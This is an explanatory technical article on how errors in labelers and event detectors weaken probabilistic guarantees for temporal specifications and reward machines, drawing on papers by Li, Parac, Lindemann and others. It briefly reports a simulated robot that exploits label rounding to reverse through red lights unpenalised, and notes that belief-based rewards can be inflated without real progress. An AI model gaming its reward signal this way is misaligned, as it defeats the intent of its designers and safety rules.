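# How Labeling Errors Affect Probabilistic Guarantees for Temporal Specifications

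## What a labeling function is and how its errors reach a guarantee

A temporal specification is a requirement on how a system behaves over time. For example, a car must never be on a crossing at the same time as a pedestrian, or a robot must collect gold and then go to the depot. Engineers write such requirements as finite automata or in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". Cars and robots behave partly at random, so the usual aim is a probabilistic guarantee, for instance that the car obeys the rule in at least 99% of runs. Software can compute or bound the probability that a system meets its specification, using a model of the system or recorded runs.

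The computation starts from labels, which are short statements about each moment, such as "a pedestrian is present". Textbooks treat these labels as correct by definition, but in a real car a neural network produces them from camera images and gets some wrong. A guarantee about the labels may therefore not hold for the actual pedestrians. How much the guaranteed probability can differ from the true one depends on how often the network errs, whether it misses pedestrians or reports ones that aren't there, and whether the car acts on the wrong labels.

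### Propositions, labels and traces

In this example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. The approach lasts ten seconds and an onboard computer assesses the situation ten times a second, so one run has 100 steps. Three atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at one moment, describe the situation: *ped* (a pedestrian is on the crossing), *red* (the car's light is red) and *in* (the car is on the crossing).

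A labeling function maps what happens at a step to the atomic propositions that hold there. If the car waits at a red light while somebody crosses, the label is {ped, red}. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, define the function on transitions, so it takes the previous state, the action and the next state and returns a subset of the propositions. The labels of one run, in order, form its trace. A trace in the example has 100 labels, each recording whether each of three propositions holds, so it contains 300 yes-or-no entries.

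A car on the road can only estimate the true labeling function, using a sensor, classifier or model called a labeler. Ordinary notation doesn't distinguish the labeler from the true function. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the example of a specification with the atomic proposition "horizontal Intruder Distance > 250", which omits both the sensor input and the chance that the perception module gets the distance wrong.

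Formulas in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, combine atomic propositions using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time.

| Operator | Holds on a trace when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds at every step | always not (ped and in): the car is never on the crossing with a pedestrian |
| eventually p | p holds at some step | eventually in: the car reaches the crossing |
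| p until q | q holds at some step, and p at every step before it | (not in) until (not red): the car stays off the crossing until the light changes |

The standard definitions use infinite traces. For runs of fixed length, engineers put a step limit on each operator, so the 100 labels determine whether the formula holds.

A reward machine does a similar job in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It is a finite automaton that reads one label per step, changes state and gives a reward. For the crossing (with a light that changes only once), it could have the states *waiting*, *cleared*, *done* and *failed*. The machine starts in *waiting*. A label without *red* moves it to *cleared*, and a label with *in* then moves it to *done* and gives a reward of 1. A label with both *ped* and *in* moves it from *waiting* or *cleared* to *failed*, as does driving in on red. Because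 its state is a memory of the run so far, the machine is sensitive to single errors. If a glint of sunlight hides the red light at step 12, the machine moves to *cleared* and stays there, even if the camera detects the light correctly from step 13 on.

*Reward Machines* (2020) assumes that the event detectors behind the labels work perfectly, but notes that this is unrealistic in many real problems. It leaves open what the machine's next state should be when a detector fails with known probability. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) report that most methods for learning a reward machine from experience still assume perfect detection, and that detection errors cause those methods to learn wrong machines.

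### Signals and margins

Signal temporal logic expresses requirements about quantities by replacing atomic propositions with inequalities on measured signals, such as d ≥ 2, where d is the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Its temporal operators have time intervals, so a formula can require that d ≥ 2 always holds between 0 and 10 seconds.

A formula of this logic is true or false on a signal, and it also has a robustness value, a number whose sign shows whether the formula is true and whose size gives the margin. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents both interpretations. For d ≥ 2, the robustness at one moment is d − 2. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest value over the interval and "eventually" the largest. For "until", each moment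 at which the second formula might come true is assigned the smaller of two values, the second formula's robustness at that moment and the first formula's lowest robustness up to then, and the result is the largest value assigned. If the car never comes closer than 3.5 metres to anyone, the rule above has robustness 1.5.

The signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem. A value of zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the closely related robustness degree as how much one can perturb the signal before the verdict changes.

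That description makes robustness useful against labeling errors. Suppose every distance the camera reports is within 1 metre of the truth. The minimum or maximum of a list of numbers moves by no more than the largest change in any entry, so the robustness of the rule is also off by at most 1 metre. A reported robustness of 1.5 then leaves a true margin of at least 0.5. With errors of up to 2 metres, the true margin could be as low as -0.5, so the reported 1.5 would not show that the rule holds.

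### Where the probabilities come from

A Markov chain moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, an agent also picks an action at each step, and the probabilities depend on both the state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation whose distribution depends on the state, such as the output of a camera that sometimes misses a pedestrian.

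*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) labels every state of a Markov chain with a set of atomic propositions. The chain generates random traces, and a formula's probability is the total probability of the traces that satisfy it.

### A bound that needs only an error rate

Each run of the car yields two traces, the true one and the one that the labeler reports. Take any formula φ that the 100 labels settle. On runs where the two traces are identical, φ holds on both or on neither. The verdicts can therefore disagree only on runs where the traces differ somewhere, and so

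|P(φ holds on the true trace) − P(φ holds on the reported trace)| ≤ P(the two traces differ).

The traces differ if at least one entry is wrong. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events influence each other. With n propositions, T steps and a probability of at most ε that any given entry is wrong,

P(the two traces differ) ≤ n × T × ε.

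A very good labeler for the crossing might get each entry wrong with probability 0.1%. The bound is then 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 30%. If a checker finds that the car keeps its rule on 99% of reported traces, we can conclude only that the car keeps it in at least 69% of actual runs on the street.

If errors are independent, all 300 entries are correct with probability 0.999^300, or 74%, so the traces differ in about 26% of runs, only slightly below the 30% bound. The traces differ in the full 30% of runs only when errors never share a run, so that three runs in ten contain exactly one error each. At the other extreme, all the errors fall in the same runs. One run in a thousand then has every entry wrong, and the traces differ in only 0.1% of runs. Real errors tend to cluster; for example, a pedestrian behind a parked van stays hidden for many frames in a row. Clustering reduces the share of runs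 in which the traces differ, but it makes belief updates less accurate when they treat every reading as independent evidence.

The bound grows with the length of the run. At 1,000 steps it reaches 300%, which is uninformative, and even if the errors are independent, the traces differ in 95% of runs. To bring the bound down to 1% over the original 100 steps, the labeler would have to err on fewer than one entry in 30,000. Propositions that do not appear in φ need not be counted, so the rule about pedestrians needs only *ped* and *in*, and its bound is 20%. The error rate ε can also be an average over the entries rather than a limit on each one, because n × T × ε stands for the expected number of wrong entries per run. That average must cover the runs that the system actually produces.

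Bian and Abate prove a closely related result. They compare two Markov chains whose step-by-step behavior agrees up to a tolerance ε, and show that the probabilities of any formula over k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is at most kε. They also show that no smaller bound holds for all such chains. Their comparison, like the exact notion of equivalence in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), pairs only states that carry the same labels, so it covers errors in the transition probabilities but does not directly cover a labeler that misreads a state. The error bound still grows with the number of steps in the same way, and their worked example illustrates how loose such bounds can be in practice. For the chance of two rainy days in a row over the next three days, a simplified weather model gives 0.3654 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact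 answer is 0.3658, so the real error is about a seventh of the guaranteed maximum.

### Which way the labeler errs

The bound above treats every wrong entry as equally harmful, which is far too pessimistic for most specifications. One example is "always not *hazard*", where *hazard* means that *ped* and *in* both hold. A false alarm can make a safe run look unsafe, but it cannot make an unsafe run look safe, because the real hazard is still in the trace. An unsafe run looks safe only if the labeler misses every hazardous step in it.

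This gives a sharper bound that does not depend on the number of steps. Let v be the true share of runs with a hazard, r the share of runs in which the labeler reports one, and m the probability that it misses the first hazardous step of a run that has one. The labeler catches a hazard in at least v × (1 − m) of all runs, and r includes all of these, so v ≤ r / (1 − m). If the labeler reports a hazard in 2% of runs and m is 5%, the true share is at most 2.1%. The general bound, with one proposition, 100 steps and 0.1% error, gives 12%.

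This requires measuring m on real hazards, which are rare. The overall error rate does not reveal m. If a hazard is present at one step in a thousand, a labeler that never reports a hazard has an error rate of 0.1%.

For "eventually in", the roles are reversed. A false report of arrival counts as success, while a missed arrival only hides a real success. In general, one can rewrite a formula so that "not" appears only directly before atomic propositions. If a proposition then appears only with a "not", reporting it too often is the safe error. If it appears only without one, reporting it too rarely is the safe error. For example, in "(not in) until (not red)", missing the red light is the dangerous error.

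A real system has several requirements, and making it better at meeting one can make it worse at meeting another. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, simulated a car that must stop if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk and must not stop otherwise. When they tuned the classifier to catch more pedestrians, it also raised more false alarms, so the car became more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none. They conclude that maximizing any single classification score will not satisfy all the requirements.

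### Judging a run and predicting a controller

The discussion so far has concerned whether a verdict based on a labeler's description of a run is also true of the run itself. This question arises when an engineer reviews recorded drives or a monitor observes a car from outside. The analysis applies however the car chose its actions, as long as the true and labeled traces come from the same run and the error rate applies to runs of that kind.

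In prediction, by contrast, labeling errors change the true trace. Suppose a controller keeps the rule in 99% of runs when the labels are perfect, and an engineer wants to know what it will do when it takes its labels from the camera. The controller acts on those labels, so a wrong label at step 20 changes where the car is at step 21.

A version of the simple bound still holds. If the labeler runs in the background while one car follows perfect labels, a second car that followed the labeler in the same circumstances would act identically until the labeler's first mistake. The two cars' probabilities of keeping the rule therefore differ by at most the chance that the background labeler makes a mistake within the 100 steps, which is again at most 30%. The argument no longer applies after that first mistake, because the second car may then be in situations where nobody has measured the labeler's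 accuracy.

With a weaker labeler the bound is useless, and one has to work out what each error leads to. In an example from Badithela and colleagues, a car starts at speed 10 and can change its speed by one unit per step. It must stop just before a pedestrian, which requires braking at all ten steps. The classifier reports the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The controller treats each report as correct, but it also slows down for objects, so mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm in the first nine steps. Only the last report must be exactly right. If errors are independent, the car stops in the right place with probability (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895 for this product, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The probability that all ten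 labels are correct is only 1.7%, so a bound that counts every wrong label as a failure would miss most of the runs in which the car succeeds.

### Getting an error bound from data

The bounds above assume that the size or frequency of the errors is known. Conformal prediction obtains an error bound from examples, without assumptions about how the labeler works or how its errors are distributed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for autonomous systems.

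Suppose the car's makers collect calibration data by recording 99 drives with a laser scanner that supplies the true distance to every pedestrian. For each drive, they note the largest error in the camera's distance estimates over the 100 steps. To get a bound that holds for a new drive with probability 90%, they sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.8 metres. On the next drive, with probability at least 90%, the camera's distance estimates stay within 0.8 metres of the truth at every step.

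The reason is that if the new drive is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, from smallest to largest. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. In general, with K calibration errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the p-th smallest calibration error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If p exceeds K, there is no finite bound, so 90% coverage requires at least 9 calibration drives and 99.9% requires at least 999.

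By this result, the true robustness of "always d ≥ 2" is at least the reported value minus 0.8 in at least 90% of drives. So at most 10% of all drives both have a reported robustness above 0.8 and break the rule. Among the drives with such a value, the probability of being safe can still be below 90%. If only one drive in ten has a value that high, the guarantee still holds even if all of those drives break the rule.

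Lindemann and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach two places whose positions it knew only through noisy sensors. The target coverage was 95%. Over 500 repetitions, the bound held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

The rank argument requires the hundred drives to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent drives from the same distribution, but not for ninety-nine summer drives and one in snow. The example uses one number per drive because successive frames of a single drive are usually not exchangeable either.

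The 90% is also an average over the draws of both the calibration drives and the new drive. The makers have only one set of 99 drives, and the coverage they get depends on which drives were drawn. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage, which is a beta distribution if the errors are continuous. For 99 drives and the 90th smallest error, it has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets yield a bound that covers less than 90% of future drives. The makers can be more confident in the coverage from their own set if they use a larger error as the bound. With the 95th smallest, about 2.5% of calibration sets fall short of 90%.

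If a car uses the bound to decide how to drive, and so keeps an extra 0.8 metres from everyone, it follows different paths than it did in the calibration drives and its camera sees different scenes. The new errors may then come from a different distribution than the old ones, and Lindemann and colleagues warn that the bound is no longer valid if they do.

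## A reward machine whose events are uncertain: the gold-mining robot

A mining robot must dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. It always knows which cell of a small grid it is in, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used this task to study how a reward machine behaves when its labels are unreliable. In 2024 Li and colleagues expanded that workshop paper into a general framework. In both versions an engineer supplies the reward machine, and only the labels are uncertain.

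The machine has two working states, *no gold* and *gold*. Digging in a cell that contains gold moves it from *no gold* to *gold*, and reaching the depot in *gold* ends the task with a reward of 1. Four cells on the far side of the grid contain gold, and two nearer cells contain pyrite. The labeler recognizes the depot perfectly, but it gives only a probability that each cell contains gold. For one of the pyrite cells, that probability is 0.6. Each move reduces the robot's reward by 0.02, so a short trip earns more than a long one if both end with gold.

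### Why the task becomes partially observable

With perfect labels, the robot would know the machine's state and could choose each action from its position and that state alone. With uncertain labels the machine's state is hidden. Li and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process whose states are pairs (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u the state of the machine. Let L be the true labeling function, and let δ(u, σ) be the state that the machine enters from u when it reads the label σ. The pair then changes according to

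P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves at random as before, and the true label of the move determines the machine's next state and the reward. The robot's observation depends only on s.

This process does not include the labeler. The labeler's output is a function of the history (the robot's observations and actions so far), so any policy that uses the output could compute it from the history instead. Replacing a good labeler with a bad one therefore does not change the best achievable reward. This argument does not cover a labeler with its own sensor, which would add to the observations. A good labeler still matters in practice because it can make a good policy much easier to learn.

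Access to the true labels doesn't change the best achievable reward either, as long as the robot observes the full state of the environment. In the gold grid, position and action determine whether a dig yields gold, so the history determines the true labels. Under partial observability, the true labels can help a great deal. In the paper's counterexample, a coin flip sets a hidden state that never changes, and the robot chooses between two actions, earning a reward whenever its action matches that state. Without labels it can only guess, but if it receives the true label after its first action, it can choose correctly from then on.

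Because of the equivalence, any learning method for partially observable problems would work in principle. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, is one example, but it would ignore the known structure of the machine. Li and colleagues instead use two modules. The first computes a belief over the machine's states, which should be Pr(u_t | h_t), the probability of each state u_t given the history h_t. The second chooses actions from the history and that belief.

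### Three ways to track the machine's state

The simplest method trusts the reported label. If σ̂_t is the label reported at step t, the estimated machine state is

û_t = δ(û_{t−1}, σ̂_t).

In the gold task, the labeler reports gold when its probability is at least 50%. One dig at the 0.6 cell then puts the machine in *gold* with certainty for the rest of the run, even though the robot is holding pyrite. Li and colleagues call this method "Naive".

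Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state. The labeler now gives a probability q_t(σ) to each possible label σ, and the new belief is

b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) × q_t(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) with δ(u′, σ) = u.

The formula divides each old state's probability among the states the machine could enter next, in proportion to how likely the corresponding labels are. It multiplies the old belief by the new label's probability, which is correct only if the two are independent.

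The third method, "Temporal Dependency Modelling", skips the labels and predicts the machine's state from the whole history:

b_t = g(h_t).

Here g can be a recurrent network trained on recorded histories and the true machine states that resulted. The network can learn, for example, that digging a second time in the same cell adds nothing.

### Repeated digging at one cell

The labeler gives another cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Suppose the robot digs there several times, and let g_k be the belief in *gold* after k digs. Under independent updating, each dig moves 30% of the remaining *no gold* probability across:

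g_k = g_{k−1} + 0.3 × (1 − g_{k−1}).

The belief is 0.3 after the first dig and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 after the second. After k digs it is 1 − 0.7^k, which is about 0.97 for ten digs.

In reality either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The second dig provides no new information, and the belief should stay at 0.3. If the labeler's probabilities are well calibrated, three in ten such cells contain gold, so a robot that digs ten times in one of them is 97% confident and right 30% of the time. (In the paper's grid this particular cell contains pyrite, so no amount of digging there would help.)

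When the readings are positively correlated, treating them as independent overstates the probability that an event has happened at least once. If the event is a goal, such as finding gold, the robot stops too early. Overstating the probability of a violation, such as running a red light, makes the robot too cautious, which is usually the safer mistake.

An easy fix for the gold grid is to update the belief only on the first dig in each cell. Li and colleagues use this rule as their third method in the gold experiments. It works because the grid has few cells and the robot knows which one it is in. A camera on a moving car almost never takes the same picture twice, so nobody can list in advance which readings repeat earlier ones, and the dependence between readings has to be learned from data.

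### Consistency and its limits

To compare the three methods in theory, Li and colleagues define a property called consistency. A method is consistent if there is an ideal labeler with which it would output exactly Pr(u_t | h_t) for every history.

| Method | Full state observable | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the reported label | consistent | not in general |
| Independent belief updating | consistent | not in general |
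| Predicting the machine state from the history | consistent | consistent |

When the robot observes the full state, the history determines the true labels, so a perfect labeler is possible and all three methods reproduce the machine's state exactly. The negative results come from small counterexamples. When a hidden coin flip decides the label, the correct belief is 50%, but a method that treats the label as correct cannot express this because it always picks a single machine state.

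In the counterexample for independent updating, a proposition is either true throughout the run or false throughout, with equal probability, and the machine moves permanently to its second state once the proposition holds. The first observation is uninformative, so the correct belief assigns 50% to each machine state. The next observation shows that the proposition was false all along, so the correct belief assigns all probability to the first state. But independent updating can only move probability forward along the machine's transitions, so the half already in the second state stays there, however good the labeler is.

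Consistency is a much weaker property than an error bound because it concerns the best possible labeler, not the one in use. The robot observes the full state in the gold grid, so all three methods are consistent there, but two of them still fail. The third is consistent almost by definition, because its ideal predictor is the one that outputs the right answer. It would be just as consistent with an untrained network.

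An error bound would use the actual labeler's measured errors to put an upper limit on how often the machine's state is wrong. For the method that trusts labels, the simple bound on differing traces applies, so the probability of a wrong state is at most the expected number of wrong labels so far. The difficulty is measuring that number on the runs the trained robot actually makes. After rounding at 50%, the gold labeler is wrong about only one of the six mineral cells. A test that digs at random among those cells would find an error rate of one in six, but the trained robot typically goes to the mislabeled cell, where the label is wrong every time.

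### Experiments with wrong labels

In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues varied the labeler's error in the gold grid from zero upwards and trained each method eight times. With perfect labels, all methods performed almost optimally. Trusting the label worked while the errors were small but failed as soon as the labeler's probability for any cell was on the wrong side of 50%. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot repeatedly dug in the same place. The version that counted only the first dig in each cell was far more robust.

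The 2024 paper adds three larger simulations, two of which had already appeared in 2022 in a similar form:

- In Traffic Light, the robot drives along a road to collect a package and returns home. Its camera faces forward, so when it reverses through the intersection it cannot see the light. If it runs a red light, the penalty arrives only when it gets home.
- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must leave with three chores done. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. Opening the door and doing each chore cost 0.05 apiece, against a reward of 1 for leaving a clean kitchen.
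- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a color, must touch the pillar of that color and no other, and then enters a portal. The colors come from a set of 18, and the car has to learn what each name looks like.

For each simulation, Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of random behavior, labeled with the true propositions and true machine states. The episodes totaled 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They recorded another 100 episodes for validation and 100 for testing, and trained the labelers and predictors for all three methods on equivalent data. They compared the policies with two baselines, a recurrent network that does not use the reward machine and an "oracle" robot with access to the true labels. Each result is an average of eight runs.

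The method that predicts the machine's state from the history came close to the oracle in every simulation, in both learning speed and final reward. The recurrent network made little progress in any of them. The other two methods did well or badly depending on the task, as the trained robots' behavior shows.

| Task | Trusting the label | Independent updating | Predicting from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
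| Gold mining | digs at the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

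The reversing robot exploits the rounding. In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues estimate that an unseen light is red 36% of the time. Because 36% is below one half, the labeler outputs "no violation". The estimated machine state therefore records no violation after the crossing, even though the crossing breaks the rule more than a third of the time. The robot does receive the true penalty during training, but much later, and the estimated state doesn't record the violation, which probably makes it hard for the robot to connect the penalty with the crossing. Independent updating keeps the 36% in its belief, and a robot trained with it learns to wait.

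In Kitchen, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Outside the kitchen, independent updating treats every step as a fresh 1/3 chance that a chore is done, so after t steps its belief that any given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps in the foyer, that is 98% per chore and about 95% for all three together, while the true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or about 4%. The robot then has no reason to accept the penalty for opening the door. The method that treats labels as correct rounds 1/3 down to zero, so it takes every chore to be undone. This is often wrong too, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which chores remain.

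Colour Matching shows that acting on labels can also reduce errors. On test episodes of random driving, only the third method tracked the machine's state well. All three still produced good policies, because the labels are uncertain mainly when the car is near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained car drives closer than that.

These results give little evidence about how well a fixed labeler would work as the policy changes. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept retraining the labelers on new data from the policy as it learned, to show that hidden information remains a problem even with practically unlimited data and no distribution shift. A robot in use would have no true labels to retrain on.

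They also tried a labeler with no task-specific training. They showed GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, rendered images of the Traffic Light grid and asked it the color of the robot's cell. With its answers, the first two methods tracked the machine's state nearly as accurately as with a labeler trained on true labels, and much more accurately than with a randomly initialized network. The test used recorded episodes, and no robot learned to drive from GPT-4o's labels. Naming a color in a simple drawing is also an easy task for a vision model.

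### What the approach requires

Training uses the true rewards, so it requires a way to tell whether the robot actually found gold or ran a red light. A simulator already has this information. In a real mine or on a real road, getting it requires better sensors or human checking. After training, the robot no longer needs the true labels.

The most accurate method also needs a state predictor built for one particular reward machine. That predictor becomes useless when the engineer changes the machine, whereas a labeler for "the light is red" can serve any task that mentions red lights. The predictor may also never learn to recognize transitions that are very rare in the training data, as serious violations tend to be. Li and colleagues warn that using it could then lead to poor outcomes.

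The 2022 version contains an optimality theorem for this method. It assumes that the policy gives every possible run some chance of occurring, that the networks are large enough, and that training finds the best possible solution for both the predictor and the policy. Nobody can verify the last assumption for a real neural network. Neither version gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. Testing the finished robot where the true rewards are available is a more practical way to get one. If 100 independent test drives all end without a red-light penalty, the true violation rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, however the labeler works. That limit applies only to drives of the same kind as the tests.

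Later work has changed the belief update without removing the independence problem. Parac and colleagues, who mainly study how to learn the machine, still use independent updating, and they observe that probability falsely builds up toward the machine's accepting state when several sensors are noisy. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) weight each label by the labeler's measured error rates and by which propositions can hold in each machine state, but their update still treats errors at successive steps as independent. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) is closer to predicting from the history. It shows that a representation learned through prediction becomes equivalent to the automaton's state if the predictions are accurate enough, even when the learner has no access to the automaton.

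## Learning a reward machine from unreliable event detectors

An engineer wrote the mining robot's reward machine by hand. Without an engineer, the robot has to infer the machine from its own episodes, and a wrong label can then cause an error in the machine itself. Such an error changes what counts as success in every later run, whereas misreading a correct machine spoils only one.

Parać, Nodari and colleagues introduced a method for this problem, called Prob-IRM, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), and Parac and colleagues extended it in 2026. Their main example is an office building on a 12-by-9 grid. A robot must go to a coffee machine and then to the office without stepping on any decorations. It knows which cell it is in, but it detects coffee, the office and decorations through unreliable sensors. It doesn't know the rule, and finds out only whether each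 episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

### What a detection is worth

Each proposition has its own yes-or-no sensor. The sensor's sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the proposition is true, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition is false. Prob-IRM combines these with a prior, the probability of the proposition before any reading, using Bayes' rule:

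P(coffee | sensor fires) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)].

Coffee is available at 2 of the 108 cells, so the prior is 2/108. If sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the probability of coffee after a detection is only 0.65. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the sensor fires on 198 of the 200 taken at coffee machines and 106 of the 10,600 taken elsewhere, so 198 of its 304 detections are correct. When the sensor does not fire, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002.

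The office occupies a single cell, so an equally good office sensor is right only 48% of the times it fires. A method that ignored every probability below 50% would discard all of the sensor's detections, so no episode would appear to reach the office.

The prior also depends on where the robot goes. If a trained robot spends one step in ten at a coffee machine, a coffee machine detection is correct 92% of the time. Parac and colleagues base the priors on how common each proposition is in the environment and do not update the sensor model during training, so the calculated probabilities are probably too low for a robot that has learned to fetch coffee.

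### Choosing a machine from doubtful traces

After an episode, Prob-IRM has a probability for every proposition at every step. It samples each entry according to its probability to produce ten possible traces, then removes empty labels and consecutive repeats. Suppose the coffee sensor fired once in a successful episode, with probability 0.65, and the office detection was certain. On average, six or seven of the ten traces will be "coffee, office" and the others just "office".

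A machine that requires only the office accepts both kinds of trace and is simpler than the correct one. The evidence against it comes from episodes that continue after the robot passes through the office without coffee. These also produce the trace "office", but with the outcome "unfinished". No machine can both accept a trace and leave it unfinished, so the learner has to select which examples to disregard.

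It does this with penalties. Each distinct trace carries a penalty that grows with the number of times it was drawn. A program called ILASP then searches for the machine with the lowest score, where

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples it gets wrong.

ILASP performs inductive logic programming, which looks for logical rules that account for a set of examples. If a trace appears only because of a rare sensor error, the penalty for ignoring it is small, and lower than the penalty for adding a rule to explain it.

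Prob-IRM also gives more weight to outcomes that are rare in the data. Without this weighting, the first reward machine it learned captured only the need to avoid decorations, because a robot that moves at random hits a decoration much more often than it delivers coffee.

### Rewards from beliefs, and when to relearn

The robot begins with a machine that accepts nothing, and it alternates between improving its policy and improving the machine. While it acts, it keeps a belief b_t over the machine's states, using the independent updating that failed in the gold mine. Its reward at each step is

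[b_{t+1}(accept) − b_t(accept)] − [b_{t+1}(reject) − b_t(reject)].

Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. The robot in Li and colleagues' experiments trained on true rewards, but this one is rewarded for raising the belief that it has succeeded. Repeated readings in one cell can raise that belief without real progress, although Parac and colleagues report that this had minimal practical impact in their experiments. A small bonus for getting closer to the accepting state speeds up training.

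At the end of each episode, Prob-IRM records the error −log p, where p is the probability that the belief assigned to the actual outcome. When the average error exceeds 0.6 (a typical p of about 55%), ILASP searches for a new machine. Averaging prevents a single bad trace from triggering a revision. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better, and policy training then restarts. Because a trained robot keeps repeating nearly the same successful route, Prob-IRM also adds example traces generated from the current machine, so that relearning does not lose the alternative routes.

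The procedure relies on knowing each episode's outcome with certainty. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this outcome. If the supervisor also made mistakes, both ILASP's examples and the relearning test would use wrong outcomes.

The method also assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor. In the office grid, coffee and the office are usually in different cells, so detecting coffee is evidence against being at the office. Prob-IRM does not use this evidence.

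### Experiments with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues tested three office tasks and three tasks in which a ball must touch moving colored balls in a given order. They set the noise by "sensor confidence", the posterior probability that an event occurred when the sensor reports it, at levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the sensor is right 80% of the time. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, it requires a sensor with 99.5% sensitivity and specificity, which is less noisy than the 99% sensor in the worked example. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in a task were noisy.

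Under these conditions Prob-IRM performed about as well as a robot with a correct handwritten reward machine, but took longer to train. The exception was the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results at 0.8. ISA, an earlier learner that assumes perfect labels, solved the office tasks without noise but did worse with noise. A recurrent network without a reward machine never solved the office tasks reliably, though it eventually learned two of the ball tasks.

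With every agent's sensors at 0.8, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, worse with four, and very badly with five. If each genuine detection has a probability of 0.8, a sampled trace retains all of them 51% of the time for three places but only 33% for five. The search for a machine also became slower on longer tasks, taking 27% of the training time on average and 75% in the worst case for the four-place task at 0.8, compared with less than 0.01% for the coffee task.

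In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine both produced mediocre policies, and Prob-IRM's was slightly worse. An accurate machine is evidently not enough when the detectors are poor.

### Errors in a learned specification

A learned machine can be consistent with every recorded episode and still be wrong. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that a robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every trace that contains the office then also contains coffee, so the learner drops coffee from the rule as unnecessary. This mistake has no effect until the robot can reach the office by another route.

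The penalties create a different problem, because the learner cannot use them to tell a rare but valid route from a sensor error. In an example from the paper, the robot may finish at either A or B. Each edge in the machine adds 6 to the total the learner minimizes, and the penalties for ignoring examples sum to 10. The correct machine needs two edges, for a total of 12. A machine with only the more common destination totals 6 plus a penalty of at most 5, so the learner never chooses the correct machine. Even with perfect labels, it can switch endlessly between "A only" and "B only" as their frequencies change. Each switch requires more data than the last, and the hundredth needs about 500 million new episodes, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice. ISA provably reaches a correct machine when labels are perfect, but Prob-IRM loses that guarantee because it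 can ignore examples.

In the main experiments the penalties add up to 3,200, so each rule counts for much less by comparison. Prob-IRM still discards any trace with a penalty below 2, which is less than 1/1,600 of the total. Discarding these traces could matter for a safety rule that is very rarely violated.

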